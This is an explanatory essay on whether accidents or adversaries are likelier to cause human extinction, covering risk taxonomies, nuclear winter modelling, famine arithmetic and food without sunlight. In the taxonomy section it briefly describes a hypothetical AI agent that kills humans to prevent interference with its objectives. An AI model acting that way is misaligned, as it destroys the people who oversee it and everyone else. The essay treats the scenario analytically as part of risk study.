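# Simple accidents and intelligent adversaries as causes of human extinction

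## What is being compared, and how do risk taxonomies draw the line?

A global catastrophe is an event that seriously damages human life across the world, whether or not anyone survives. Human extinction is the death of every human being, either at once or because the survivors fail to recover. Either could begin with something nobody intended, such as an asteroid impact, a large volcanic eruption or a false missile alarm. Either could also be the work of an adversary, meaning an agent, human or artificial, that seeks an outcome harmful to others and adapts when they resist. Researchers in existential risk studies have spent some twenty-five years listing such threats, sorting them and trying to estimate how likely each one is. Whether simple accidents or intelligent adversaries are the greater danger is mostly a question of fact, but people who answer it often have different outcomes in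 mind, so the definitions matter more than usual.

### Catastrophe, existential risk and extinction

There is no agreed threshold for how much damage makes a catastrophe global. Sundaram and Mani (2025), in *Existential Risk and Global Catastrophic Risk*, a review for the United Nations Office for Disaster Risk Reduction and the International Science Council, found thresholds in the literature of 10 million deaths (or 10 trillion dollars of economic loss), the death of 10% of the world's population, and the death of 25%. With more than eight billion people alive, 10% is over 800 million deaths, some eighty times the lowest threshold. The influenza pandemic of 1918 killed 100 million people by the highest estimate, or 5.4% of humanity at the time, so it meets only the lowest threshold. Covid-19 also meets it if the true toll was near the upper estimate of 20 million. By that threshold, global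 catastrophes without an intelligent adversary are fairly common. At 10%, Sundaram and Mani can name only the Black Death and, with much dispute, the aftermath of a prehistoric eruption in Indonesia.

Existential risk is a wider idea than extinction risk. In *Existential Risks*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2002) used the term for any threat that would either destroy intelligent life originating on Earth or permanently and drastically limit its potential. A permanent, repressive world government would count, even though humans would survive. His definition fits poorly with one of his own examples, a badly programmed superintelligence that annihilates humankind, because the machine would itself be an intelligence originating on Earth. Beard, Rees and colleagues (2023), in *The Era of Global Risk*, suggest that it might be best to separate the two kinds of risk. That is good advice for a comparison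 that involves adversaries, because an adversary may want to rule people rather than kill them. Because existential risk is the wider category, a person's probability for existential catastrophe gives at most an upper limit on their probability for extinction.

Extinction is much harder to bring about than catastrophe. A disaster that killed 99.9999% of the people now alive would leave about 8,000 survivors. In *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*, Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg (2020) count even that as extinction only if the survivors fail to recover. However, they add that anything able to kill so large a share must have some way of reaching essentially everyone.

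### Simple triggers and the systems they strike

A trigger is the event that starts a catastrophe, as distinct from the process that spreads it. Tonn and Stiefel (2013), whose scheme Sundaram and Mani summarise, describe a general path to extinction in which a trigger brings down institutions such as food and health systems, and a large part of the population dies. Civilisation and its technology then collapse, and the survivors live in scattered enclaves. Eventually the few who remain cannot adapt, and natural disasters kill them. In their worked example the trigger is the destruction of the world's oil resources, but many other events would start the same sequence, and the later stages do not depend on whether anyone intended the trigger.

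A catastrophe can be complex even when its trigger needs few independent steps and no plan. For example, one faulty sensor or program can produce a false warning of incoming missiles. In a world without nuclear weapons, this would be a minor technical fault. It is dangerous because decades of engineering, rivalry and deliberate policy have left states with large arsenals that, as Bostrom points out, they keep on hair-trigger alert.

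Liu, Lauta and Maas (2018), as described by Sundaram and Mani, define risk as hazard multiplied by vulnerability, and either factor can turn a misfortune into a threat to the species. In these terms, a false alarm combines a small hazard with a huge vulnerability. The UN disaster office took a similar approach in 2023, according to Existential Crunch's *What could go wrong?*, a survey of attempts to list possible catastrophes. It looked for hazards that could set off worldwide cascades when they meet matching vulnerabilities and exposures.

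Kreienkamp and Pegram (2020), discussed in Jones's *Beyond 'Error and Terror'* (2023), class asteroid impact and nuclear war together as severe but not very complex. They contrast both with climate change, where feedbacks and hidden connections produce frequent surprises. That description fits an asteroid impact better than a nuclear war, whose outbreak depends on alert procedures, alliances and what each side believes about the other. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues note that even with an asteroid, a full explanation of the disaster has to include why people failed to prevent it.

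A low-complexity trigger does the most damage when it hits a single point of failure, meaning something that a whole system depends on and that has no adequate substitute. According to Sundaram and Mani, Mani and colleagues (2021) used the related term "pinch point" for regions where global systems such as shipping lanes and submarine cables run close together near volcanoes, so that an eruption well below the largest class could do damage around the world.

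### Error and terror

Bostrom sorted existential disasters by how they end, and called the sudden extinctions "bangs". A bang, in his definition, results from either an accident or a deliberate act of destruction. He then ranked the bangs he could think of, the most probable first:

1. Deliberate misuse of nanotechnology
2. Nuclear holocaust
3. The shutdown of a computer simulation in which humanity is living
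4. A badly programmed superintelligence
5. A genetically engineered biological agent
6. Accidental misuse of nanotechnology
7. Something unforeseen
8. Disasters from physics experiments
9. Naturally occurring disease
10. Asteroid or comet impact
11. Runaway global warming

Supervolcanoes are missing, along with solar flares and gamma-ray bursts, because Bostrom thought them too unlikely to do the job.

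Bostrom's list of extinction risks ranks deliberate misuse of self-copying machines the size of bacteria first and accidental misuse of them sixth. He reasoned that responsible engineers can design away most of the accident risk, for example by making the machines depend on a chemical that does not exist in the wild. A malicious builder would leave such precautions out. Natural events rank near the bottom, below both kinds of misuse.

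Bostrom offered the order of his list as a basis for discussion and gave no calculation for it, and the machines in his top entry remain hypothetical nearly a quarter of a century later. He also saw that the line between accident and intent can blur. States could in principle have used nuclear technology only for power stations, but they chose to build arsenals, which created a risk of accidental war. A government may even make its own control systems risky on purpose, so that its opponent faces a threat that leaves something to chance. If a war then starts by mistake, it results from a risk the government deliberately created.

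The astronomer Martin Rees gave the distinction the names that stuck, "error" and "terror". In *Apocalypse Now*, a review of Rees's book *Our Final Century* (2003), Grayling found both in the nuclear, biological and environmental chapters. The Independent's *Our Final Century by Martin Rees* identified "bio-error or bio-terror" as his chief worry. Rees later told Scientific American that these two ranked highest among the risks he saw for the next ten to twenty years, and that some people worry too much about asteroids. On the website Edge, he applied the distinction to computer networks, which could suffer a breakdown that spreads around the world or an attack by criminals or hostile nations.

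According to Jones, Rees argues that advanced technology gives individuals and small groups a destructive power that only governments used to have. The equipment for making a lethal substance is often also used in ordinary medicine or farming, so a terrorist and someone who causes an accident may use similar tools and skills, and differ only in their aims. In his preface to *The Era of Global Risk*, Rees writes that the worst threats are no longer natural ones, since people now cause them or at least make them worse.

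Jones objects that the pair places too much responsibility on individuals and leaves out the institutions and economic systems that shape their incentives and the barriers they face. She cites Kuhlemann (2019), who complained that risks with a clear villain or blunderer get more attention than slow, messy risks from gradual damage to shared goods. The objection is strong for nuclear war, because an officer who misreads an alarm makes an error, but governments put the missiles there. It is weaker for an engineered pathogen, because Rees's worry is that a small group could carry out most of the steps by itself.

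### What breaks, how it spreads, why nobody stops it

*Classifying global catastrophic risks* (Avin, Wintle and colleagues, 2018) first sorts catastrophes along three dimensions other than blame.

One dimension is the critical system that fails. Avin and colleagues define a critical system as any system or process whose disturbance beyond some limit could significantly reduce humanity's ability to survive in its current form. They arrange these systems in levels, with stable physical conditions at the bottom, followed by the workings of cells and bodies, then ecosystems, then social and technical systems such as food supply and health care. The upper levels rely on the lower ones.

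Risks also differ in how they spread across the globe. A regional crop failure threatens most of humanity only if something carries the failure further. A large enough asteroid can affect the whole globe directly. Dust and toxins travel through air and water. Viruses, computer worms and, in a looser sense, ideas copy themselves as they spread, and human travel and communication networks speed them up.

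The remaining dimension is the failure of prevention and mitigation, which may lie with individuals (short-term thinking, poor perception of risk), with institutions, or with relations between states. Avin and colleagues illustrate it with the 2011 Fukushima nuclear accident. A tsunami struck the plant, but the authorities that supervised Japan's nuclear industry also had to promote it.

In their example of an asteroid strike, prevention fails because people lack the technology to deflect the asteroid. The impact raises dust that spreads around the world and blocks sunlight for long enough to undermine the global food system. A very large volcanic eruption or a nuclear war would follow nearly the same steps, but the particles would be mainly sulphate after an eruption and soot from burning cities after a war. All three events can cause abrupt sunlight reduction, a sudden fall in the sunlight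 reaching the ground that lasts for months to years. When a nuclear war causes it, it is called nuclear winter. Nearly all human food comes from plants that need light or from animals that eat such plants, so a long enough darkness threatens mass starvation.

Food grown by sunlight is therefore the clearest candidate in the literature for a single point of failure. Asteroid impacts and volcanic eruptions are natural events, while a nuclear war may start by mistake or by decision, but all three could block the sunlight that crops need. Avin and colleagues conclude that ways of producing food without sunlight would help against all three, so these methods may deserve more attention than they get from people who study each threat alone.

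Intent plays only a small part in this scheme. Avin and colleagues compare a pandemic that begins because a country spent too little on veterinary surveillance with one that begins when a pathogen escapes from a laboratory. Both harm the human body and spread in the same ways, and they differ only in which precaution failed. The scheme may be enough for a planner who has to feed or treat survivors, but it is less useful for comparing accidents with adversaries, because an adversary can choose which critical system to attack and keep working on the precautions until one fails. Avin and colleagues remark in passing that human-made risks are far more likely than natural ones to cause a severe global catastrophe, but they cite Rees's book for this and give no figures.

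### From origin to endgame

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues observe that harmful and unprecedented things happen all the time, but almost none of them could end the species. They explain this by three layers of defence. Prevention stops most catastrophes from starting, response contains most of those that do start before the damage becomes global, and resilience means that enough people would survive most global catastrophes to rebuild. A threat has to get through all three layers to cause extinction, and their taxonomy gives it a separate label for how it gets through each one.

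**Origin** describes how a threat gets past prevention. A natural risk, such as an asteroid, arises outside human control. Human-made risks are classified by how many people it takes to produce them and by what those people know and intend. The boundary between few and many people is soft, somewhere between a hundred thousand and a million. When few people are involved, the risk is *unseen* if they do not know of the possible harm, an *accident* if they foresaw that harm was possible but did not intend it, and *malicious* if they intended it. When many people are involved, the corresponding terms are *latent*, *commons* and *conflict*. Asbestos was a latent risk, though never an extinction risk, because builders used it widely before anyone realised that it caused disease. Burning fossil fuel while fully aware of the damage is a commons risk. War is a conflict risk because the participants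 intend harm, though mostly as a means to something else.

"Accident" has a narrower meaning in this taxonomy than in ordinary speech, where it means harm that nobody intended and so also covers unseen, latent and commons risks. Only the malicious and conflict classes begin with an intention to harm. Counting classes doesn't establish probability, but it does show that extinction could happen in several different ways without an adversary.

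**Scaling** describes how damage becomes global despite the response. A *large* risk, such as an asteroid, is already huge when people first get the chance to react. A *leverage* risk grows through a few enormous steps, usually because somebody designed a system to concentrate power or control. For example, a few individuals in a chain of command can set off a nuclear war. A *cascading* risk, such as an epidemic, grows through many moderate steps. Cascades normally leave more time to respond, unless they are very fast, hard to recognise, or likely to break down cooperation among the people who must respond.

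**Endgame** describes how a global catastrophe overcomes humanity's resilience and causes extinction. Some threats kill everyone directly, and these fall into three kinds. A *ubiquity* risk is present everywhere people could live, and the standard example is a deadly gamma-ray burst that strikes the entire planet. A *vector* risk, such as a pandemic, travels with people, but to kill everyone it would still have to reach disaster shelters, submarine crews and isolated peoples. An *agency* risk reaches everyone because some actor is trying to reach them. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues set aside the possibility that any other kind of threat would reach everyone by luck, because only an actor with a purpose can anticipate where survivors will hide.

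Other threats cause extinction without killing everyone at once. A *habitat* risk ruins the environment people live in, for instance by preventing crops from growing for many years. A *capability* risk removes some ability that society needs in the long run. One example is a collapse of civilisation from which nobody manages to rebuild. Extinction might follow hundreds or thousands of years later, from a danger that an advanced society would have survived easily.

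Cotton-Barratt and colleagues apply the labels to five examples:

| Example | Origin | Scaling | Endgame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terrorists release an engineered pandemic | Malicious | Cascading | Vector |
| An asteroid strike causes an impact winter | Natural | Large | Habitat |
| A false alarm triggers a nuclear war, and a nuclear winter follows | Accident | Leverage | Habitat |
| A conventional proxy war escalates to nuclear war and causes irreversible collapse of civilisation | Conflict | Leverage | Capability |
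| Unforeseen rapid learning produces an AI agent that kills humans to pre-empt interference with its objectives | Unseen | Leverage | Agency |

Nuclear war appears twice, with different labels for how it starts and how it ends. The weapons and the leverage are the same in both cases. In one, a machine malfunction starts the war, and everyone starves in the darkness that follows. In the other, governments escalate deliberately, and some people survive, but their descendants never recover. A single probability for "nuclear war" would not distinguish between these cases.

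### The probability of getting through all three layers

The three layers lead to a short formula for the probability p that a given risk causes human extinction within some period, say by 2100:

p = c × g × e

Here c is the probability that the risk gets past prevention and causes a catastrophe, g is the probability that such a catastrophe becomes global, and e is the probability that a global one ends in extinction. Because a risk can reach each stage only through the one before, the product of the three is exactly the probability that the risk causes extinction, and the difficulty is in estimating their values.

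Still, the formula shows how accidents could be the more likely cause of a global catastrophe while adversaries are the more likely cause of extinction. The probability of a global catastrophe is c × g, and multiplying that by e gives the probability of extinction. Suppose, using invented figures, that an accident has a 10% chance of happening this century, a 50% chance of then becoming global, and a one in 1,000 chance of then killing everyone. Suppose also that an adversary has a 0.1% chance of launching a catastrophe this century, the same 50% chance of making it global, and a 50% chance of then killing everyone. The accident is a hundred times more likely to cause a global catastrophe (5% against 0.05%), but the adversary is five times more likely to cause extinction (one in 4,000 against one in 20,000). Real values could easily reverse either result, and comparing only c or only e is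 not enough to show which danger is greater.

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues use the formula to decide where to spend money. Halving any factor halves p, so it makes sense to target the one that is cheapest to halve. A large asteroid impact is global from the start, so g is close to 1 and effort should go into deflecting the asteroid or securing food afterwards. With a large enough budget, they would strengthen all the layers, because each becomes more expensive to improve as the easy measures run out.

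They admit leaving out interactions between layers and between different risks. This matters because one global catastrophe might weaken every defence against the next, and two in quick succession could cause extinction even if neither would have done so alone. The time limit is also a problem. A capability risk that takes a thousand years to play out adds almost nothing to the probability of extinction by 2100, even if the catastrophe makes eventual extinction certain.

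### Where intention enters

Because origin and endgame have separate labels, a catastrophe can be classed as intentional at its origin, its endgame, both or neither. The asteroid and the false alarm are intentional at neither. The terrorists' pandemic is intentional only at its origin, because once the pathogen is released nobody steers it towards the survivors, and it has to reach them as a natural disease would. None of the five examples is intentional at both, as a catastrophe would be if an adversary started it and then pursued the survivors.

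A deliberate act can also create the conditions for an accident that nobody intended. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues describe the deadliest accident in aviation history, in which two aircraft collided on a runway. A terrorist attack at another airport had forced controllers to reroute traffic, and the resulting congestion blocked the separate routes that normally kept taxiing aircraft away from those taking off.

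The AI example is the reverse. Its makers do not foresee what their system will become, so its origin is unseen, and Jones accordingly lists a badly programmed superintelligence under "error". In the endgame, however, the machine deliberately wipes out humanity because people might interfere with its objectives. The same threat therefore counts as an accident if sorted by origin and as an adversary if sorted by endgame. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues called the case speculative in 2020, and they also hedge the middle label, since the system might gain its power through many rapid steps (a cascade) instead of one discrete improvement in an algorithm. They also allow for an agency risk without any intent to kill, in which an actor tries to reach every person on Earth for some other purpose and kills them all by mistake.

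## How does a loss of sunlight become a famine, and could anyone survive it?

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues classified five catastrophes. Two of them, the asteroid strike and the nuclear war that begins with a false alarm, are the only ones in which nobody sets out to cause the disaster or to hunt down the survivors. Both would kill most of their victims through abrupt sunlight reduction and the famine that follows it. That famine is therefore the first thing to examine when asking whether a catastrophe without an adversary could cause human extinction.

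### From particles to hunger

Almost all weather happens in the troposphere, the lowest layer of the atmosphere, which is about 8 kilometres deep at the poles and 17 at the equator. Smoke there lasts only days or weeks, because it settles or rain washes it out. In the stratosphere above, the air gets warmer with height, so it hardly mixes vertically, and there is almost no rain. Particles that reach it can stay for years, according to the US National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), a review that Congress ordered. Winds carry them around the world. A small amount of soot at 20 kilometres can therefore do more harm than a large amount at 5.

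The ground darkens at once and the land cools quickly, while the sea takes longer. In 2022, a team led from Rutgers University simulated the climate after six injections of soot, from 5 to 150 teragrams (million tonnes). In the mildest case, sunlight over the world's cropland fell by 10 watts per square metre and the air there cooled by up to 1.5 °C. In the worst, sunlight fell by 130 watts per square metre and the air cooled by up to 14.8 °C. For comparison, the world was on average about 5 °C colder than now during the last ice age.

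A colder surface evaporates less water, so rainfall drops too, especially in monsoon regions. Crops ripen more slowly, and frost may kill them before they mature. *Multidecadal global cooling and unprecedented ozone loss following a regional nuclear conflict* (Mills et al., 2014) simulated the effects of 5 teragrams of soot from a war between India and Pakistan. According to *The Impact of a Regional Nuclear Conflict Between India and Pakistan* (Hess, 2020), killing frosts in that simulation shortened the growing season by up to 40 days in the second to fifth years. Where it is barely warm enough to farm, losing that many days can mean losing the whole crop.

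The Rutgers team fed its climate results into a model of maize, wheat, rice and soybeans. With 5 teragrams of soot, the calories from these crops fell by an average of 7% over the first five years. With 47 teragrams they fell by up to 50%, and with 150 teragrams by about 90% in the third and fourth years. Even 7% would be a larger drop than any since global records began in 1961. Fishing could not fill the gap, because farmers produce 24 times as much food by dry weight as wild fisheries, and plankton would grow more slowly.

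After that, much depends on governments. Russia and the United States, both large food exporters, would suffer severe crop losses. A government that expects years of bad harvests will probably ban exports, and countries in Africa and the Middle East that rely on imports would then run short of food. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, in *Cascading Disasters, Systemic Risks, and Nuclear War*, expects even a limited nuclear war to raise food prices and disrupt water and power far from the explosions.

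### Why the kind of particle matters

Tonne for tonne, soot is the worst of the likely particles. It is black, so it absorbs sunlight, warms the air around it and rises with that air. In simulations reported in *Climatic consequences of regional nuclear conflicts* (Robock et al., 2007), strong subtropical sunshine lifted smoke high into the stratosphere. On a smaller scale, smoke from real forest fires in Canada in 2017 and Australia in 2019 and 2020 rose in the same way and stayed up for many months, though it contained at most 0.02 teragrams of soot.

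Modellers describe how long soot lasts by its e-folding time, the time it takes for the amount to fall to 1/e, or about 37%, of what it was. If T is that time in years, the fraction left after t years is

fraction left = e^(−t/T)

A famine that people might endure for two years is much more dangerous if it lasts for six, so it matters how long soot stays in the stratosphere. Mills and colleagues calculated that the soot would take 8.7 years to fall to about 37% of its initial amount, while earlier studies had found between 4 and 6.5 years. At the 8.7-year rate, 56% of the soot remains after five years, compared with 29% at the 4-year rate.

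Volcanoes cool the world mainly with sulphate, tiny droplets of acid that form from sulphur dioxide gas. The droplets are pale and scatter light more than they absorb it. Much of the scattered light still reaches the ground, so a tonne of sulphate darkens the surface less than a tonne of soot does. Sulphate also absorbs too little sunlight to warm the air around it and rise much, and most of it falls out within a few years. In very large eruptions, each extra tonne cools less, because crowded droplets merge, and bigger droplets fall faster and block less light per tonne. Volcanic cooling has still caused severe famines, for example after the eruptions of Laki in Iceland in 1783 and Tambora in Indonesia in 1815. After Tambora, farmers in New England sold animals they could no longer feed.

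How long rock dust stays in the air depends mostly on the size of its grains. A small grain's falling speed increases roughly with the square of its diameter, so a grain ten times as wide falls about a hundred times as fast. Grains a tenth of a millimetre across come down within a day, but grains a hundredth of that width can stay up for a year or more. *Influencias astronómicas sobre la evolución geológica y biológica de la tierra* (2025) uses three simple radiation models to estimate how much a veil of dust cools the ground. The models leave out the heat that moving air carries, so they are better for explaining the effect than for forecasting it.

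Optical depth measures how thick each of these veils is. The share of direct sunlight that gets through a veil of optical depth d is e^(−d), which is 37% when d is 1 and 5% when d is 3. Doubling a veil of depth 3 blocks only another 4.7% of the original sunlight, because only 5% was still getting through. The National Academies therefore warn that the loss of light may stop growing in proportion to the smoke. More smoke could still prolong the darkness.

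### The Chicxulub impact

The best evidence for an extreme loss of sunlight comes from an asteroid impact 66 million years ago. The asteroid, about 10 kilometres wide, struck a shallow sea at Chicxulub, on what is now Mexico's Yucatán peninsula. The impact threw up pulverised rock, along with sulphur from the sulphate-rich seabed. Burning forests, and perhaps oil-bearing rock at the site, added soot.

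Researchers disagree about whether soot, sulphate or dust did most of the damage. Bardeen and colleagues (2017) simulated 15,000 teragrams of soot, a hundred times as much as in the Rutgers team's worst nuclear war. In their simulation, photosynthesis was impossible for more than a year, and the continents cooled by as much as 28 °C. Brugger and colleagues (2017) simulated the effects of sulphate instead, and found that the average global surface temperature stayed below freezing for 3 to 16 years. Senel and colleagues (2023) measured fine dust grains from a site in North Dakota and found that such dust could have remained in the air for up to 15 years and stopped photosynthesis for almost two. In the models that produce near-total darkness, the darkness lasts for one to two years and the cold lasts considerably longer.

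About 75% of known species died out. On land, hardly any animal heavier than about 25 kilograms survived, apart from some relatives of crocodiles. The survivors included small mammals, some birds, turtles, lizards, snakes and frogs. Many of them could shelter in burrows or water, and cold-blooded animals need little food. Diet seems to have mattered too. Freshwater animals did better than most, probably because many of their food chains start with dead plant matter, which is still there when plants stop growing. Some of the surviving birds may have lived on seeds in the soil.

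Humans are too heavy to be on that list, but the weight limit probably reflects how much food large animals need and how few of them there were. Unlike dinosaurs, people can store food for years, burn fuel to keep warm and decide who eats.

Brian Toon, an atmospheric scientist who has studied nuclear winter since the 1980s, also compares nuclear war to the Chicxulub impact. In the notice for his 2026 Stanford University lecture, *The Science of Nuclear Winter*, he says the impact's environmental effects were physically similar but more extreme. He adds that estimates of deaths in a nuclear war range from none to everyone on Earth. Much of that range comes from disagreement about the smoke.

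### How many people would a nuclear winter kill?

The Rutgers team produced the best-known estimates, of more than 2 billion deaths after a war between India and Pakistan and more than 5 billion after one between the United States and Russia. It combined its climate and crop models with a model of marine fisheries, then worked out how many people each country could feed at the end of the second year. Four of its six cases show the range:

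| Soot (teragrams) | Weapons used | Yield of each (kilotons) | Direct deaths | People without food after two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100 | 15 | 27 million | 255 million |
| 16 | 250 | 15 | 52 million | 926 million |
| 47 | 500 | 100 | 164 million | 2.5 billion |
| 150 | 4,400 | 100 | 360 million | 5.3 billion |

The first three are wars between India and Pakistan. In the last, weapons hit cities in seven countries, including the United States, Russia and China. The team assumed that all international food trade stops, that people eat all stored food in the first year, and that half of the grain that normally goes to livestock goes to people. Each government gives as many people as possible a survival ration of 1,911 kilocalories a day, and everyone else gets nothing. The calculations use the 2010 population of 6.7 billion.

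The headline figure for India and Pakistan is based on a bigger war than the two countries could probably fight at present. Together they have around 350 warheads, most with yields well below 100 kilotons. The 5-teragram case is closer to what their current arsenals could produce, and it leaves about a tenth as many people without food as the 47-teragram case. That is still many times the lowest threshold for a global catastrophe.

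Some of the team's assumptions make the result too pessimistic, and others make it too optimistic. Farmers in the model don't switch to hardier crops, and nobody develops new foods. But the model also leaves out shortages of fuel and fertiliser, the extra ultraviolet light from a damaged ozone layer, and the chance that governments distribute food badly. The largest uncertainty is the amount of soot in the stratosphere, which the team took from previous work.

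### Why Reisner and colleagues found no nuclear winter

Reisner and colleagues (2018), in *Climate impact of a regional nuclear weapons exchange*, simulated the same war as Mills and colleagues, with India and Pakistan each exploding fifty 15-kiloton weapons. Although both groups used the same climate model, Reisner's group, at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, also simulated the fires instead of assuming how much soot they would send up. The fires made about 3.7 teragrams of soot, but the vast majority never rose above weather systems. Significant effects on global surface temperature lasted no more than five years, and none of the simulations produced a nuclear winter.

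When the Los Alamos group put 5 teragrams directly into the upper troposphere, as Mills and colleagues had done, it got a similar climate result to theirs. That narrows the dispute a great deal. The two groups agree on what high soot does to the climate and disagree about how much gets there. Hess compares their assumptions in detail:

| | Mills and colleagues | Reisner and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
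| Fuel | Estimated from the population density of Indian and Pakistani cities | A suburb of Atlanta, with about 1 gram per square centimetre |
| Fire | A firestorm, as at Hiroshima | A mass fire, but no firestorm |
| Starting height of the soot | About 9 to 13.5 kilometres | Mostly below 12 kilometres |
| Fate of the soot | 60–70% reaches the stratosphere within weeks | Most stays below 9 kilometres, where rain removes 78% in two months |

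In a firestorm, many fires merge into a single rising column that sucks in air from all sides and can carry smoke very high. Experience from the Second World War suggests that a firestorm needs at least 4 grams of fuel per square centimetre. Robock and colleagues objected in 2019 that the Atlanta suburb had too little fuel for a firestorm, while every Indian and Pakistani city in the scenario had enough. They also criticised the choice of dry, stable air. Rising smoke normally gains extra lift when moisture in it condenses, although the resulting rain can wash soot out.

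Reisner and colleagues replied with two more simulations. Four times the fuel made only about twice as much soot, and 72 times the fuel made about six times as much, because the fire ran short of oxygen. They argued that a firestorm is unlikely in modern South Asian cities because their many concrete buildings would collapse into rubble and smother the flames. They also said their own soot figure was 10 to 100 times too high, because they had assumed all the carbon in the fuel became soot. If they are right, this correction matters more than the argument about Atlanta. However, they based it on burning vegetation, and plastics and oil in a city make far more soot than wood does.

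Researchers at Lawrence Livermore, the other main American weapons design laboratory, tested the same war in *Examining the Climate Effects of a Regional Nuclear Weapons Exchange* (2020). They simulated individual fire plumes and fed the soot into a climate model. According to ZME Science, the simulated world cooled by 1 to 1.5 °C when dense city districts burned, with little or no effect when suburbs burned. This supports the critics of the Los Alamos study on the importance of fuel, but it doesn't settle how well bombed concrete districts would burn.

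These findings don't show that a war between the United States and Russia would be harmless. Reisner and colleagues studied a hundred small weapons, and a large war could burn far more fuel in many more places. But the findings do make any precise death toll less reliable. The National Academies suggest 2,000 warheads as a baseline for a large war, less than half the number in the Rutgers team's worst case, and consider it more likely that a country would use about half its arsenal than all of it.

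### What the National Academies concluded, and the work since

The National Academies' committee examined each step from the choice of targets to the effects on society, looking for the most uncertain ones. It did no modelling of its own and did not estimate deaths. It found relatively large uncertainties in how urban fires and their smoke behave and in how ecosystems and people respond. The uncertainties also accumulate, because each step takes its input from the one before. The committee wants different research groups to run the same scenarios through their models, as climate scientists already do for global warming.

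Ross (2025), in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, points out that scientists have mostly split by employer on this question since the 1980s. Those at universities and civilian government agencies tend to find severe cooling, while those at the weapons laboratories tend to doubt it. He thinks the laboratories have an institutional interest in doubting it, because a threat to attack is not credible if the attack would starve the attacker's own country. He is probably partly right, but the Livermore result doesn't fit the pattern very well, and the laboratories' motives are not evidence about how concrete burns. A United Nations panel expects to publish its own assessment in 2027.

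The 2026 studies mostly explore what would happen if the soot did reach the stratosphere. Ranjithkumar and colleagues at the University of Exeter assumed that a war on the border between Ukraine and Russia put 5 teragrams of soot there. Piacente (2026), in *Un conflicto nuclear en la frontera entre Ucrania y Rusia podría alterar*, reports that the Northern Hemisphere would cool by about 1 °C in the first year, with drops of up to 5 °C in Russia, and that the disruption would last about six years. Around 40% of the long-lived radioactive material would fall in the Southern Hemisphere. *Impacts of Nuclear War on Human Health from Changed Surface Ultraviolet Radiation* (2026) estimates that even a war between India and Pakistan would damage the ozone layer enough to cause thousands of additional skin cancer deaths in the United States, China and Russia, spread over as much as a century. That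 is a serious harm, but a famine could kill far more people.

### How long would the food last?

The world's cereal stocks could feed everyone a survival ration for roughly six to seven months. At the end of a season, they come to about 900 million tonnes. At about 3,500 kilocalories per kilogram, that is about 3.15 × 10^15 kilocalories. Feeding 8.2 billion people the survival ration of 1,911 kilocalories a day for a year takes about 5.7 × 10^15 kilocalories, so the stocks would last about 0.55 years.

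This assumes that people eat all the grain themselves, that none of it spoils and that countries share it. But China holds around half of the world's stocks. The date of the disaster matters too, since granaries are fullest just after a harvest.

The next step is to work out how many people a reduced harvest could feed. In 2010 the world's food supply came to 2,855 kilocalories per person per day, and households wasted about 20% of it, which left 2,284. If a catastrophe removes a fraction L of this food, the share of people who could have the survival ration is

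share fed = 2,284 × (1 − L) ÷ 1,911 ≈ 1.2 × (1 − L)

A loss of up to 16% of the world's food leaves enough for everyone, if people share it. A loss of 50% leaves enough for 60% of people. In the Rutgers team's worst case, with half of the animal feed going to people, the world loses 77% of its food, and the formula gives 27%. The team's own result was about 20%, because it assumed that no food would cross a border. The difference of about 7 percentage points is nearly half a billion people, who die in the model because borders are closed, even though the world has enough food for them.

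Stocks could help a little more if governments rationed them from the beginning. Spread over five years, they would feed another 11% of the population each year. But few governments would find it easy to hold back grain while people were already hungry.

By the same formula, this famine is far from causing extinction. Even if the world lost 99% of its food, the rest could keep about 1.2% of people alive, or almost 100 million. A famine kills everyone only if food production stops almost completely for longer than any group's supplies last.

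### Food without much sun

The engineers David Denkenberger and Joshua Pearce argued in *Feeding Everyone No Matter What* (2014) that other food sources could replace sunlit farming for several years. They considered more than ten, and later research has concentrated on a few. People can grow mushrooms on dead wood, turn plant fibre into sugar, and feed natural gas to bacteria that make edible protein. Cattle and other grazing animals can eat plants that people cannot, but they breed too slowly to feed everyone within five years.

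Jehn and colleagues (2024) modelled seaweed farms in the conditions of a nuclear winter. In the model, seaweed still grew well in tropical seas, partly because colder surface water mixes more with the nutrient-rich water below. They estimated that farms could supply the equivalent of 45% of human food demand within 9 to 14 months. Much of that would be animal feed and biofuel, since people can safely eat only a limited amount of seaweed. Rivers and colleagues (2024) modelled several such measures across the whole food system and found they could prevent much of the famine if trade continued.

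Farmers already grow seaweed and mushrooms for sale, and companies sell bacterial protein as animal feed. But nobody has tried to expand production of any of these at close to the speed in the models, and doing so would take power, steel, rope, ships and skilled workers. The Rutgers team doubted that people could make all the necessary changes in time to affect the second year's food supply.

Denkenberger and Pearce also say that they assume global cooperation and ask what is technically possible. Rivers and colleagues rely on trade too, whereas the Rutgers team assumes there is none. The two sets of results therefore differ as much in their assumptions about trade as in the foods they consider. A real crisis would probably fall between them, with some trade among friendly neighbours and very little aid to distant countries.

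Seaweed needs some light, so it would be no use in the darkest months after an impact like Chicxulub. Wood and natural gas would still be available. People who lived on mushrooms and wood sugar would in effect be feeding on dead plants, as many of the survivors did 66 million years ago.

### Who would be left?

The species survives if one group large enough to rebuild lives through the dark years. Ten thousand people on the survival ration need about 2,000 tonnes of grain a year. A large grain ship carries around 60,000 tonnes, enough calories to feed that group for thirty years. Grain doesn't keep that long in a ship's hold, and people also need vitamins, warmth and clean water, but the amounts needed are small compared with what is already in storage. Some groups would have such supplies by luck.

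Islands in the Southern Hemisphere have the best chances, because most targets and most of the soot would be in the north and the surrounding ocean cools slowly. In the Rutgers team's simulations, Australia could feed itself even in the worst case, because wheat grew nearly as well there as before, or better. Boyd and Wilson (2023) looked for island nations that could grow enough food in a severe nuclear winter and keep a complex society running, and identified Australia, New Zealand, Iceland, the Solomon Islands and Vanuatu.

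In their closer study of New Zealand, however, Boyd and Wilson warn that its society could break down quickly if trade stopped and nobody had prepared. The country could grow more than enough food, but it imports much of its fuel and cannot make many essential machine parts. It might also receive large numbers of refugees, and an enemy that deliberately targeted the islands would pose a different problem. Still, a breakdown of industrial society in New Zealand would fall far short of killing everyone there. It would matter for extinction mainly if the survivors never recovered and some later disaster killed them.

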